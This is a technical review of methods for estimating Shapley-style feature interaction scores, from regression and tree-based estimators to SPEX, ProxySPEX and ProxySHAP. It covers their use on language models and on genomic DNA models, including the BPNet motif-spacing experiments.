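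*Approximating Shapley Interactions With Marginal Contributions* (Kolpaczki, Edelmann and Muschalik, 2026) returns to random orders with a method called Permutation-IQ. It samples marginal contributions, the changes in output when one feature joins a coalition, instead of discrete derivatives. A pair's discrete derivative is the difference between two marginal contributions, so a contribution of "never" carries information about its pairs with all the other words, not only those next to it in the order. Kolpaczki and colleagues argue that sampling marginal contributions uses the collected outputs more efficiently.

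### Fitting the scores by regression

Tsai and colleagues estimate Faith-Shap's scores by solving its regression on a sample of coalitions, which they draw with probability proportional to the KernelSHAP weights.

Here the noise comes from interactions that the fit leaves out. When these are large, the result depends on which coalitions are sampled. If a model contains only single effects and pairs, a fit up to pairs recovers them exactly once there are enough different coalitions, whereas *SHAP-IQ* would still have sampling noise. Raising the order also adds unknowns. With 14 features there are 105 scores up to pairs and 469 up to triples. With 1,000 features there are 500,500 scores up to pairs, so the fit needs at least about that many runs unless it assumes that most scores are zero. The matrix in the standard solution would take about two terabytes.

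Least-squares estimates of this kind have weaker guarantees than sampling, and *SHAP-IQ* notes that their theory is poorly understood. The regression for Faith-Shap was nevertheless more accurate than *SHAP-IQ* on film reviews, though it was less accurate on an artificial game with 30 features. That game adds up 50 AND functions over groups of all sizes, and the regression probably did worse there because a fit with only pairs leaves much of the game unexplained.

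KernelSHAP-IQ, by Fumagalli and colleagues, extends regression to the Shapley interaction index. It first estimates the Shapley values, subtracts their predictions from the outputs, and fits the pair scores to the remainder. It then does the same for triples. The pair estimates converge to the index as the sample grows, but convergence for higher orders is still a conjecture. Errors accumulate, because a poor estimate of the Shapley values distorts the remainder used to fit the pair scores.

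Fumagalli and colleagues also tried a simpler version of KernelSHAP-IQ that fits all orders at once. It doesn't converge to the interaction index however many coalitions it uses, but it was often more accurate with few model runs. KernelSHAP-IQ clearly beat the sampling methods on bicycle rentals and house prices. On film reviews, it did about as well as the stratified method for pairs and better for triples.

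### How many model runs each index needed

Tsai and colleagues counted the model runs needed to bring the average squared error of the pair scores below 0.001. They computed the scores for a BERT classifier on 15-word film reviews and a tree-based model on bank marketing data with 17 features, and averaged the results over 50 inputs and 20 random seeds.

| | Film reviews | Bank data |
|---|---|---|
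| Faith-Shap, regression | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor, permutation sampling | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction index, permutation sampling | 3,960 | 10,422 |
| All coalitions | 32,768 | 131,072 |

An average squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03 per pair. That is small next to the scores reported for the strongest pairs in film reviews, which range from 0.28 to 0.82 in absolute value.

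Each of the table's three rows measures error against the exact values of a different index, so the table doesn't show that Faith-Shap is the better index. An error of 0.03 also matters more for an index whose scores are smaller. The estimators differ too, and separating their effect from that of the index would require using regression and permutation sampling to estimate the same index. The later results for KernelSHAP-IQ suggest that much of the gap comes from the estimator, because regression also beat permutation sampling for the Shapley interaction index. The counts also leave out single-word scores, which Shapley-Taylor gets exactly from one run each.

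### Models with cheap exact scores

The structure of some models makes exact scores practical to compute. A decision tree, for example, sends an input through a series of tests to a leaf that holds a number. If a test needs a masked feature, one common rule is to follow both branches and weight each by the share of training data that took it. The tree's output is then a sum over leaves, and each leaf contributes a product with one factor for each feature on its path.

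Suppose a leaf has the value 8 and its path tests two features. Half of the training cases pass the first test, a quarter of those pass the second, and the input passes both. With both features masked, the leaf contributes 8 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1. Keeping only the first feature doubles this to 2, keeping only the second quadruples it to 4, and keeping both gives 8. The pair's Möbius coefficient is 8 − 2 − 4 + 1 = 3, which also equals 1 × (2 − 1) × (4 − 1). Keeping a feature that is not on the path multiplies the contribution by 1, so every interaction that includes it is zero at this leaf.

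*Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) uses this product form in its method, TreeSHAP-IQ. The method stores the sums over coalitions as polynomial coefficients and computes exact scores in one pass through the tree. For a model with many trees, it adds up the scores from each tree. The computation for order $s$ is proportional to the product of the number of leaves, the depth of the tree and $\binom{n-1}{s-1}$. With 20 features, pairs take 19 times as much computation as single features, and triples take 171 times as much.

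TreeSHAP-IQ was about 10,000 times faster than naive computation on credit data with 20 features, but no faster on housing data with 8. Muschalik and colleagues computed scores up to order seven for one credit prediction and found that interactions beyond order five were almost zero. The scores are exact only for the masking rule above. Replacing masked features with values from a background dataset multiplies the computation by the number of rows in that dataset.

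*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* introduces GraphSHAP-IQ for networks that take a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes. Each layer updates a node using its direct neighbours, so after two layers a node's state depends only on nodes at most two steps away. If the prediction is a sum of terms that each depend on one node's final state, a group of atoms can have a nonzero Möbius coefficient only if it fits inside one of these neighbourhoods. In a chain of 30 atoms, a two-step neighbourhood has at most five atoms, so at most 30 × 2⁵ = 960 model runs are needed, instead of about a billion for all coalitions. This reduction disappears if the neighbourhoods cover most of the graph, or if a nonlinear final layer mixes all the nodes.

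A third approach replaces the model with one whose interaction scores take little compute. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* fits a surrogate that is multilinear, meaning linear in each feature when the others are fixed. One evaluation of such a function can replace an average over coalitions. For example, $x_1x_2$ at (1/2, 1/2) equals 1/4, its average over the four coalitions of two features set to 0 or 1. Similarly, four evaluations of the surrogate give $D(t)$, the average discrete derivative whose integral over $t$ is a pair's Shapley interaction index. With $n$ features, $D(t)$ is a polynomial of degree at most $n-2$, so its values at $n-1$ points determine the index. For 20 features, that takes four evaluations at each of 19 points, or 76 per pair.

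A multilinear function of 20 features still has about a million coefficients. The surrogate stores them as a tensor network, a set of small linked tables whose product gives the full table of coefficients. The tables stay small if a few numbers can summarise how one part of the input interacts with the rest, and they grow when the two parts interact in many unrelated ways. This method, TN-SHAP, was 25 to 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ at similar accuracy on standard tabular datasets. However, its scores are exact only for the surrogate, and fitting the surrogate takes additional computation, which the method spreads over a group of nearby inputs. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the surrogate the same connections as an input graph, so that tables link only where nodes do.

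### The shapiq library

Many of these methods are available in shapiq, an open-source Python library that Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues released in 2024. It extends the shap package, which mainly computes single-feature scores. The user supplies a model and data, then sets the maximum interaction order and the number of model runs. The library contains seven estimators for interactions and uses TreeSHAP-IQ for tree models. When there are few features, it can also compute exact values for 20 indices and related quantities.

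The library also includes exact scores for 2,042 test cases, so researchers can check a new estimator without rerunning a model on every coalition. Such checks are useful because largely the same group developed SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ and TreeSHAP-IQ, and ran most of the comparisons among them. But it is practical to compute exact scores for an arbitrary model only for small inputs, and the tests on real data described here used between 8 and 17 features. These tests are good evidence about which estimator to choose for a short sentence or a small table, but much weaker evidence about which to choose for a 1,000-word document.

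## Reaching inputs with thousands of features, 2025–2026

Fitting a score for every pair of words is impractical for a 1,000-word document. SPEX (February 2025), ProxySPEX (May 2025) and ProxySHAP (May 2026) avoid most of that work by searching for the few strong interactions. All three rely on the sparsity that researchers had found in shorter inputs, and SPEX and ProxySPEX work in the Fourier basis.

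### SPEX: making coefficients collide on purpose

SPEX first gives every word a random label, a string of $b$ zeros and ones. A group's label is the sum of its members' labels, added digit by digit with 1 + 1 = 0. SPEX then makes $2^b$ masks, one for each possible string. A mask keeps a word if the mask's string and the word's label share a 1 in an odd number of positions. With $b = 8$ there are 256 masks, however long the input is.

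A small Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 numbers, which we can think of as bins. Each bin contains the sum of the Fourier coefficients of all the groups with one label:

$$U(j) = \sum_{T:\ \mathrm{label}(T) = j} F(T)$$

Kang and colleagues call this the aliasing property. Suppose that $b$ is 2 and that only "never" and "fails" affect a model's output on a 1,000-word review. The output is 0 with neither word, −1 with either one alone and 2 with both. If "never" has the label 01 and "fails" has 10, the pair has 11. Four masks then give the correct coefficients, which are −1/2 in bin 01, −1/2 in bin 10 and +1 in bin 11. But a quarter of all possible groups have the label 11, so the +1 could belong to any of them.

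To find out, SPEX runs the same masks again with a chosen set of words $P$ flipped, so that every word in $P$ is masked where it was kept and kept where it was masked. Flipping leaves the size of each coefficient unchanged and reverses its sign if the group contains an odd number of the flipped words:

$$F_P(T) = (-1)^{|T \cap P|}\,F(T)$$

By the shift property, flipping only "never" changes bin 11 from +1 to −1, so the group in that bin contains "never". Flipping 1,000 words one at a time would identify the group but take 1,000 more sets of masks.

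Fewer flips are enough if each one covers many words. With the words numbered in binary, the first flip covers every word with a 1 in the first digit, the second covers every word with a 1 in the second digit, and so on. The ten resulting signs give the word's number when the group has only one word, but for a pair they give only the XOR of the two numbers, so words 3 and 4 would produce the same signs as word 7 alone.

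SPEX therefore chooses the flips from a BCH code, an error-correcting code. The signs in a bin act as a received message, and the bin's weaker coefficients act as noise that corrupts some of the signs. The standard decoder recovers the group if the group's size plus the number of wrong signs is at most $t$. With $t = 5$, it can recover a group of three words despite two wrong signs, but a group of five only if every sign is right. SPEX also uses a decoder that tries other values for the least certain signs and can recover some groups beyond this limit.

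Decoding works when one strong coefficient dominates a bin. SPEX repeats the procedure with $C = 3$ independent sets of labels, so groups that collide under one set will probably be separate under another. With 100 strong coefficients and 256 bins, each coefficient has a 68% chance of being alone in its bin under one set of labels and a 97% chance of being alone under at least one of the three.

After decoding a group, SPEX checks that its label matches the bin, estimates its coefficient from all the shifted copies, and subtracts that coefficient from the bins the group falls into under all three sets of labels. A bin that contained two strong coefficients may now contain one, so SPEX runs the decoder again, repeating until it finds nothing new. The recovered coefficients form a surrogate model, and closed formulas convert them into Shapley values, Möbius coefficients and all the interaction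 indices discussed earlier.

The number of model runs is approximately

$$C \cdot 2^b \cdot t \log_2 n$$

With $C = 3$, $b = 8$ and $t = 5$, this is about 38,000 model runs for 1,000 features. The actual number is 43,008 for any input of 974 to 1,992 features, because BCH codes come in fixed lengths and SPEX also needs one unflipped set of masks. The number grows slowly with input length, and is already 21,504 for 12 to 36 features. All the masks are fixed in advance, so the runs can be done in parallel.

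### How much additive scores miss on language models

Kang and colleagues compared explanations on three tasks. The first used a DistilBERT sentiment classifier on 160 film reviews of 8 to 2,047 words. The other two used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to answer questions. HotpotQA questions require combining sentences from several Wikipedia articles, and each sentence was a feature. DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph, and each word was a feature.

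They fitted each method to masked inputs and tested its predictions on 10,000 new random masks per input; the table shows the resulting faithfulness (R²). The Banzhaf values come from a regression on random masks, so apart from fitting error they are the best additive explanation for this test. The last column gives the best Faith-Banzhaf fit of order two to four that was practical to compute.

| Task and input length | SPEX | Banzhaf values | Faith-Banzhaf |
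|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | – |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

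On questions about short articles, scores for single sentences explain 38% of the variation in the answer's probability, and adding interactions raises this to 87%. This is the clearest measurement of what additive explanations miss on a language model. The gap is smaller for long inputs, at 12 percentage points for the longest reviews and 4 points for DROP paragraphs of 256 to 511 words. The conference poster gives slightly smaller gains over additive methods for longer reviews, falling from 19 to 9 points.

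Part of the narrowing may come from SPEX itself. As inputs get longer, the number of bins stays the same and more weak coefficients fall into each one. The average number of coefficients SPEX found per review dropped from about 370 in the shortest group to 82 in the longest. Those 82 coefficients still predicted the output better than one score for each of more than 1,000 words.

SHAP did very badly on this test, with an R² of −17 on the longest reviews (a negative R² is worse than always predicting the average). This is weak evidence against SHAP for its own purpose, because the test masks keep about half of the words and KernelSHAP gives such inputs little weight, so the fair comparison is with Banzhaf values.

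HotpotQA also includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. One question asks which day of the week a magazine comes out, given that it nominated the actor George Rainsford for an award in 2017. One sentence names the TV Choice Awards, another says that *TV Choice* is a weekly magazine, and a third says that it goes on sale every Tuesday. In an input of 128 sentences, SPEX returned these three as the most important third-order interaction.

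To measure this over the dataset, Kang and colleagues took each method's ten strongest interactions and calculated the share of sentences in each that annotators had labelled. SPEX beat the better of third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf by 8.8 percentage points with 1,344 masks, 9.2 points with 5,376 and 6.2 points with 21,504. However, the chart on the poster is marked only up to 30%, so most of the sentences in the top interactions were unlabelled. An interaction consisting of a single labelled sentence also gets a full score, so a high score would not prove that a method had found the right combination. A model may also answer from sentences that a human would not need.

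### The trolley problem

The most complete case study, by Kang and colleagues, examines a model's wrong answer to a variant of the trolley problem. In the usual problem, a bystander must decide whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley heading towards five people. In this variant, the answer is obvious because the trolley is heading away from the five people, who are tied to the track, and pulling the lever might strain the bystander, who hasn't stretched. The model must answer true or false to the statement "You should not pull the lever."

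The correct answer is "true", but GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered "false" 92.1% of the time. To find out why, the researchers masked words in the story and recorded the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False".

SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", and its scores for the last sentence, about stretching, suggested that the sentence helped. SPEX found a strong negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". These words are typical of the original problem, so the model may have matched the prompt to that problem and given the usual answer despite the changed direction.

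*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the two explanations. Replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect on the answer, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero.

This is better evidence than a faithfulness score because the test used complete, readable sentences instead of masked ones. However, the post gives no exact rates, and it doesn't report the effect of replacing only "pulling" and "lever", or of replacing four other words. So the result shows that the four words together matter and that "trolley" alone does not, but not that the effect needs all four.

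The explanation for one model's mistake did not carry over to a second model that made the same mistake. Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct answered correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 attempts. SHAP attributed its errors mainly to later words such as "pulling" and "lever", while SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence and found a strong interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, which supports the SPEX result and is surprising because the sentence should have made the right answer easier. The model still failed in most attempts without it.

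### ProxySPEX: letting trees do the search

Tens of thousands of runs are expensive for a large model. ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, reduces them by using the tendency of strong interactions to contain strong smaller ones. It works in four steps:

1. Mask the input at random many times and run the model on each copy.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from which features were kept. This method builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.
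3. Compute the exact Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest, usually about 200.
4. If it improves predictions on held-out masks, re-estimate those coefficients by regression on the collected outputs.

Trees suit this task because they split, at each step, on the feature that most reduces their error. Suppose the output is 1 only when two words are both present. Splitting on either word separates an average of 0 from an average of 1/2, so the tree makes that split and then finds the second word. If the output is 1 when exactly one of the two words is present, the average is 1/2 on both sides of either split. Neither split reduces the error, so the tree may never find the pair. Simulations by Butler and colleagues confirmed that boosted trees do worse on sparse functions without a nested structure, in which the features that interact also have effects on their own.

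Extracting the coefficients takes only averages and differences. A tree for "never fails" might test "never" first and "fails" next. Where "never" is masked, the outputs 0 and −1 average −1/2 and give a coefficient of +1/2 for "fails". Where it is kept, the outputs −1 and 2 average 1/2 and give a coefficient of −3/2. Averaging the two branches gives 0 for the constant and −1/2 for "fails". Half the difference between the branches gives −1/2 for "never" and +1 for the pair, the same coefficients that SPEX recovered from its bins. A tree of depth $d$ can have up to $4^d$ coefficients, so this step becomes slow for deep trees.

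Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on the film reviews and MS-COCO image-caption pairs in which they had measured sparsity, and on DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words and HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences. The models were DistilBERT, two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, and CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image. They used between 2 and 8 times $n\log_2 n$ masks, or about 6,900 to 27,700 for a 400-word input.

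ProxySPEX was on average about 15% to 25% more faithful than the LASSO, a regression that gives single-feature scores and sets many of them to zero. As masks were added, ProxySPEX kept improving after the LASSO had stopped. SPEX was competitive with the LASSO only at the largest numbers of masks. On reviews and captions, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, because training the trees also takes time.

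Random masks rarely test inputs that are almost complete, but Butler and colleagues also tested such inputs directly. They used each surrogate to choose a few features whose removal should change the output most, then removed them from the full input. Removing the features ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than removing those the LASSO chose. This supports the claim that the interactions matter for the original prediction. However, the test measures how well a method picks a set of features and doesn't check the individual interaction scores.

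ProxySPEX also applies to features other than inputs. In one case study, the features were attention heads, the components of a language model that pass information between words, and the value function was accuracy on history exam questions with some heads switched off. The heads ProxySPEX kept gave higher test accuracy than those the LASSO kept and the best of 5,000 random selections, at every level of pruning tested in three groups of layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Interactions accounted for more of the effect in deeper layers, mostly between heads of the same layer. In another study, the features were training images, which takes far more computation because each mask requires training a new image classifier.

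### ProxySHAP: exact scores and an optional correction

Scores read from a surrogate are scores of the surrogate. If the trees fit the model badly, collecting the exact coefficients of the trees doesn't remove the error. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* addresses this with ProxySHAP, which uses the linearity of the indices. If $\hat v$ is the trees' prediction of the value function, then the index of any group $S$ is

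$$I_v(S) = I_{\hat v}(S) + I_{v - \hat v}(S)$$

The first term is exact and the second is a correction that ProxySHAP estimates by sampling.

The exact term is a sum of contributions from the trees' leaves. A coalition reaches a leaf if it contains every feature in one set and none in another. In the "never fails" tree, one leaf has the value −1 and is reached when "never" is kept and "fails" is masked. It adds −1 to the Möbius coefficient of "never" and +1 to that of the pair. The leaf for "fails" alone also adds +1 to the pair's coefficient, and the leaf for both words adds its value of 2, for the correct total of 4. A leaf's contribution to an index depends on its value and on how many features it requires, excludes and shares with $S$. The computation for one group is therefore proportional to the size of the trees and doesn't grow exponentially with their depth.

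As with TreeSHAP-IQ, a group can have a nonzero score only if all its members appear on the same root-to-leaf path. A tree with 64 leaves and a depth of six has at most 64 × 15 = 960 pairs that share a path, however long the input is, so the program can go through the leaves and ignore all other pairs. The program was orders of magnitude faster than the Fourier extraction in ProxySPEX, and it supports up to ten indices.

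The correction applies the sampling method of *SHAP-IQ* to the trees' errors, using the same masks that trained the trees. With the correction, the scores become exact once the sample contains every coalition. The difficulty is noise. When masks are drawn so that every coalition size is equally likely, the variance of the estimate for a group of $s \ge 2$ features is at most of the order

$$\frac{\|v\|_\infty^2\; n^{\,s-1}}{m}$$

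where $m$ is the number of masks and $\|v\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of the function being estimated. For single features, $\log n$ replaces $n^{s-1}$. The theorem assumes masks that are independent of the function, so it does not strictly cover a correction that reuses the training masks.

For the correction, the function is the trees' error. With 10,000 masks, and ignoring the unknown constant, the typical noise in a pair score is at most about 4% of the largest error for 20 features and about 32% for 1,000 features. For triples among 1,000 features, the limit is ten times the largest error. The correction adds noise to every group, including the hundreds of thousands of pairs that the trees score as exactly zero. It therefore hurts when the trees already fit fairly well and the input is long, because it removes a small systematic error and adds a larger random one.

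In tests on 32 tabular datasets, the correction reliably improved single-feature scores. With enough masks it also improved pair scores, but by less as the number of features rose. For groups of three or more features, it could make scores worse even in medium-sized inputs. The recommendation is to use it when there are fewer than 30 features, or when the number of masks is much larger than $n^{k-1}$ for scores up to order $k$. In the experiments, medium-sized inputs needed more than 10,000 masks.

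### Tests on 54 datasets and on CLIP

The main comparison averages over 30 inputs from each of 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and image-text pairs. It measures the squared error of the scores relative to their true size. ProxySHAP had lower error, often by orders of magnitude, than ProxySPEX, previously the best method with few model runs, and KernelSHAP-IQ, previously the best with many. A simpler version that uses a linear model instead of trees was competitive and sometimes better, but it becomes impractical for long inputs because it needs one term for every group of features. Tuning the trees' settings lowered the error considerably, and a fixed set of good settings did as well as full tuning with small and medium numbers of runs.

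Testing the accuracy of interaction scores requires knowing the true scores. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* computes these from all coalitions only for inputs of up to 25 features. For larger tables, it explains tree models, whose exact scores are easy to compute but which a tree-based surrogate naturally fits well. ProxySHAP also kept its lead on transformers, graph networks and synthetic functions, which for small inputs answers much of the concern that its lead depends on explaining tree models. These results don't show how accurate the scores are for a language model reading 1,000 words.

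Exact scores can't feasibly be computed for CLIP either, so the test measured how well the explanations identify important features. It used two versions of CLIP and 200 image-caption pairs from MS-COCO, each with about 60 to 72 patches and words. One curve records the model's output as features are added in order of importance, and another records it as they are removed in that order, so a good ranking leaves a large area between the curves. With 1,000 to 100,000 model runs, ProxySHAP gave a better trade-off between this area and computing time than ProxySPEX or FIxLIP, an existing regression method for such models. Consistent with the rule of thumb, the correction didn't improve the result, and it took about ten times as long.

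### What one explanation takes and leaves out

If a model takes one second per run, the 43,008 runs SPEX uses on a 1,000-word document take about 12 hours without parallel computing, and a tenth as many runs still take more than an hour. This is practical for investigating one important mistake, as in the trolley case, but too slow for explaining every answer a system gives.

For models that write text, the methods also reduce a whole answer to one number. In an example from Kang and colleagues, the question is about the weather during the Rio Carnival. The answer contains two claims, that the carnival takes place in summer and that summers are hot and humid, which may depend on different documents. A single score for the whole answer can't show which document supports which claim. The score also falls when the masked input leads the model to express the same facts in other words. An analyst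 can score each claim separately, with one surrogate per claim.

SPEX and ProxySPEX can both fail without any sign in the surrogate. When there are many important interactions, SPEX can't separate the coefficients that share a bin, and ProxySPEX's trees may miss interactions whose smaller subsets have only weak effects. Measuring faithfulness on new masks reveals these failures, so users should do it for every input. On Llama's answers about paragraphs and articles, SPEX's average R² ranged from 0.48 to 0.87, so for some inputs the listed interactions left about half of the variation unexplained.

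## Interactions in genomic models and the biology that can test them, 2018–2026

A good fit on new masks shows that a list of interactions describes the model, but not that the interactions exist outside it. There is no obvious experiment to test that for a film review, but in genomics a biologist can change the same letters in the DNA of living cells and measure what happens.

DNA is a string made up of four bases, A, C, G and T. Some stretches encode proteins. Others, called regulatory DNA, control when and where genes are active, largely by attracting proteins called transcription factors. Each transcription factor prefers a short pattern of bases, called its motif. The human factor AP-1, for example, binds to TGAGTCA. Two factors may bind better when their motifs are close together or in a certain order, and biologists call such rules motif syntax. Geneticists use the word epistasis for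 an interaction between mutations, where the effect of one depends on another.

Researchers train neural networks to predict laboratory measurements, such as how strongly a transcription factor binds, from DNA sequence. They then look for interactions the network has learned between bases or motifs. DNA has no neutral base to use as a mask, so most methods replace a base with another base, or a motif with random bases.

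### Mutating one base and rescoring the others

Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, introduced Deep Feature Interaction Maps. The method computes an importance score for every base, mutates one base $s$, computes the scores again, and records how much the score of each other base $t$ has changed:

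$$\mathrm{FIS}(t \mid s) = C_X(t) - C_{X'}(t)$$

Here $C_X(t)$ is the score of base $t$ in the original sequence $X$, and $X'$ is the sequence with $s$ mutated. If the importance score were the drop in output when $t$ is mutated, the difference would be exactly the discrete derivative of the two bases with all the others in place. Greenside and colleagues use gradients and DeepLIFT, which are quicker because they score all the bases in one backward pass through the network. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity for a reference sequence. A map of 1,000 bases, each with three possible mutations, takes 3,001 backward passes, while testing every pair of mutations would take about 4.5 million runs of the network.

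The method is fast, but any fault in the importance scores carries over to the interactions. Greenside and colleagues recommend computing the maps with more than one kind of score. To mutate a whole motif, they replace each of its bases with a blend of all four in their background proportions, an input that no real DNA could produce.

They first tried the method on random sequences labeled positive only if they contained the motifs of both factors, ELF1 and SIX5. Only pairs of these two motifs got high scores. This is a fairly easy test because the other two motifs in the sequences had no effect on the label, so a method that only picked out important motifs would also have passed.

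The evidence from real data is better. In a network trained on binding in a human blood cell line, motifs for GATA1 and TAL1, two factors that earlier experiments had shown bind together, interacted most strongly when they were within 20 bases of each other. Some pairs interacted at distances of up to 70 bases, and a separate study of natural genetic variation had found that mutations in GATA1 motifs affect TAL1 binding up to 75 bases away. The interaction and its range therefore agree with known biology, although Greenside and colleagues did no new laboratory work.

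They also examined Cbf1, a yeast factor that binds to CACGTG. An earlier team had measured its binding to more than a million sequences with this core and five variable bases on either side. Only $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, such sequences exist, so mutating a flanking base should rarely produce one unlike the training data. The map showed a strong interaction between a T just before the core and an A just after it. The earlier team had found the same pair by fitting a linear model with pair terms to the same network, so the agreement is between two analyses of one model. The map also showed a new interaction, between the T before the core and a T two places after the core, which the existing measurements could confirm or refute.

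In a third application, for all five factors tested, genetic variants known to change a factor's binding had stronger interactions with nearby bases than variants known to have no effect. This shows that the network is sensitive to variants that affect binding, but not that the method correctly identified which bases they interact with.

### Moving two motifs apart

Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, tested a predicted interaction in cells. Their network, BPNet, reads 1,000 bases of mouse DNA and predicts, base by base, where four transcription factors (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) bind. On chromosomes left out of training, the predicted positions matched the measured ones about as well as a repeat of the experiment did.

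To study a pair of motifs, they insert motif A into random DNA and record the height of the predicted binding peak. They then insert motif B at a chosen distance, subtract the signal B produces there on its own, and divide the new height by the old one. Suppose the peak is 0 with neither motif, 10 with A alone and 18 with both, and B alone contributes 2. The corrected height is 16 and the ratio is 1.6. The discrete derivative of the two motifs is 18 − 10 − 2 + 0 = 6, and the ratio equals 1 plus this interaction divided by A's height alone.

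Repeating this over a range of distances showed that a second Nanog motif nearby strongly increased predicted Nanog binding, by an amount that rose and fell with distance. Other analyses of the network and the genome found a period of about 10.5 bases, the length of one turn of the DNA double helix, so Nanog binds best when the partner motif is on the same side of the DNA. The effect was strongest within 35 bases. A Sox2 motif also increased Nanog binding in this periodic way, but a Nanog motif did not increase Sox2 binding. This asymmetry is possible, even though the discrete derivative treats both of its features alike, because BPNet has a separate output for each factor, which makes Nanog binding and Sox2 binding two different value functions.

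Random DNA with two inserted motifs is unlike the genomic regions BPNet was trained on, so the network's predictions for it could be wrong. Avsec and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on real genomic sequences, replacing one existing motif with random bases. The effects were smaller, but the distances and directions were much the same. The spacing also appears in the data independently of the network. Nanog motifs in the genome tend to lie at multiples of about 10.5 bases from each other, and measured binding is higher at those spacings. *MEPP*, a statistical method that looks for motifs around bound sites without using a binding network, also found Sox2 motifs at a period of about 10 bases around bound Nanog motifs.

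Frequent spacings alone would have been a poor guide to which motifs interact. Among all motif pairs, 83% of the most common 1% of distances came from retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that have copied themselves around the genome along with their motifs.

The team used CRISPR to change two bases in either a Sox2 motif or a Nanog motif at one site in the genome of mouse stem cells. Breaking the Sox2 motif removed Sox2 binding there, almost eliminated Nanog binding close by, and reduced it at the Nanog motif. Breaking the Nanog motif left Sox2 binding unchanged. BPNet had predicted all of this, so the experiment confirms the direction of the interaction, at least at this site. It didn't test the periodic spacing, because it didn't move either motif. A test of spacing would shift one motif by about five bases, half a turn of the helix, to check that Nanog binding falls, then by another five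 to check that it recovers. The two edited motifs are also about 120 bases apart, well beyond the range where the predicted interaction is strongest.

*Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, from April 2026, applied the same kind of experiment to many more motifs. It tested 138 composite motifs (pairs of motifs that the models had identified together) and found that 67 had a significant joint effect beyond the separate effects of their motifs. Some pairs needed a particular spacing, often about 7 or 11 bases between the motifs' centres. Others interacted over a range of distances, but the interaction weakened with distance, and beyond about 100 bases the motifs acted independently. For p53, which binds as a pair of identical proteins, the predicted spacing matched the known separation of 4 bases. For some other pairs, such as two RUNX motifs, researchers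 had reported a joint effect but hardly studied its spacing, so the predicted spacing is still a hypothesis.

### Interactions that come from the scale

Suppose a stretch of DNA has three AP-1 sites, and breaking any one divides the output by five whatever the state of the others. The output is 125 with all three intact, 25 with two, 5 with one and 1 with none. Even so, the discrete derivative for breaking two sites while the third is intact is 5 − 25 − 25 + 125 = 80. Every pair has this same positive interaction, and there is also a third-order interaction of 64. On a logarithmic scale the outputs are evenly spaced and all the interactions disappear.

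This is a serious problem in genomics, because measurements often level off at the top, when a site is always occupied, or at the bottom, when only background signal is left. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, address it with a surrogate called SQUID. They make 100,000 copies of a sequence with about 10% of the bases mutated, run the network on each, and fit

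$$\phi = \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} \theta_{ij}(x_i, x_j), \qquad y = g(\phi)$$

The first equation sums the effects of single bases and pairs of bases. The second passes the total through a curve $g$, which SQUID learns from the same data, so that pair terms do not have to account for levelling off. A further component lets the scatter around the curve vary.

In a network that predicts how accessible DNA is to proteins, almost any two mutations within an AP-1 site reduced the output to background level. Seitz and colleagues then fitted SQUID around each of 50 genomic sequences with two AP-1 sites. Mutations within one site interacted positively, because the first already destroys the site and the second can do no more harm. Mutations in different sites interacted negatively on average, because either site can partly compensate for losing the other.

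For one sequence with three AP-1 sites, the surrogate with the curve gave positive interactions for some pairs of sites and negative interactions for others. Every pair had a positive interaction of similar size when the surrogate left out the curve, as in the example above. An analyst who used this simpler surrogate would have reported three interactions that were mostly effects of the curve.

The curve can also absorb interactions that matter to biologists. If either of two sites is enough to switch a gene on, the output is 0 with no sites and 1 with one or two. The output depends only on the number of sites, so a curve can reproduce it without a pair term. Whether this redundancy counts as an interaction depends on how one chooses to describe the system. But no steadily rising curve can explain a mutation that raises the output in one sequence and lowers it in another, and interactions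 of that kind survive any change of scale. A curve also cannot explain an interaction that changes with distance while each motif's own effect stays the same, because the sum fed into the curve would be the same at every distance. The periodic Nanog pattern is therefore hard to dismiss as an artefact of scale. The same argument supports the finding in *ChromBPNet* that FOS and TEAD motifs increase accessibility by more than the sum of their effects, but only at certain spacings and orientations.

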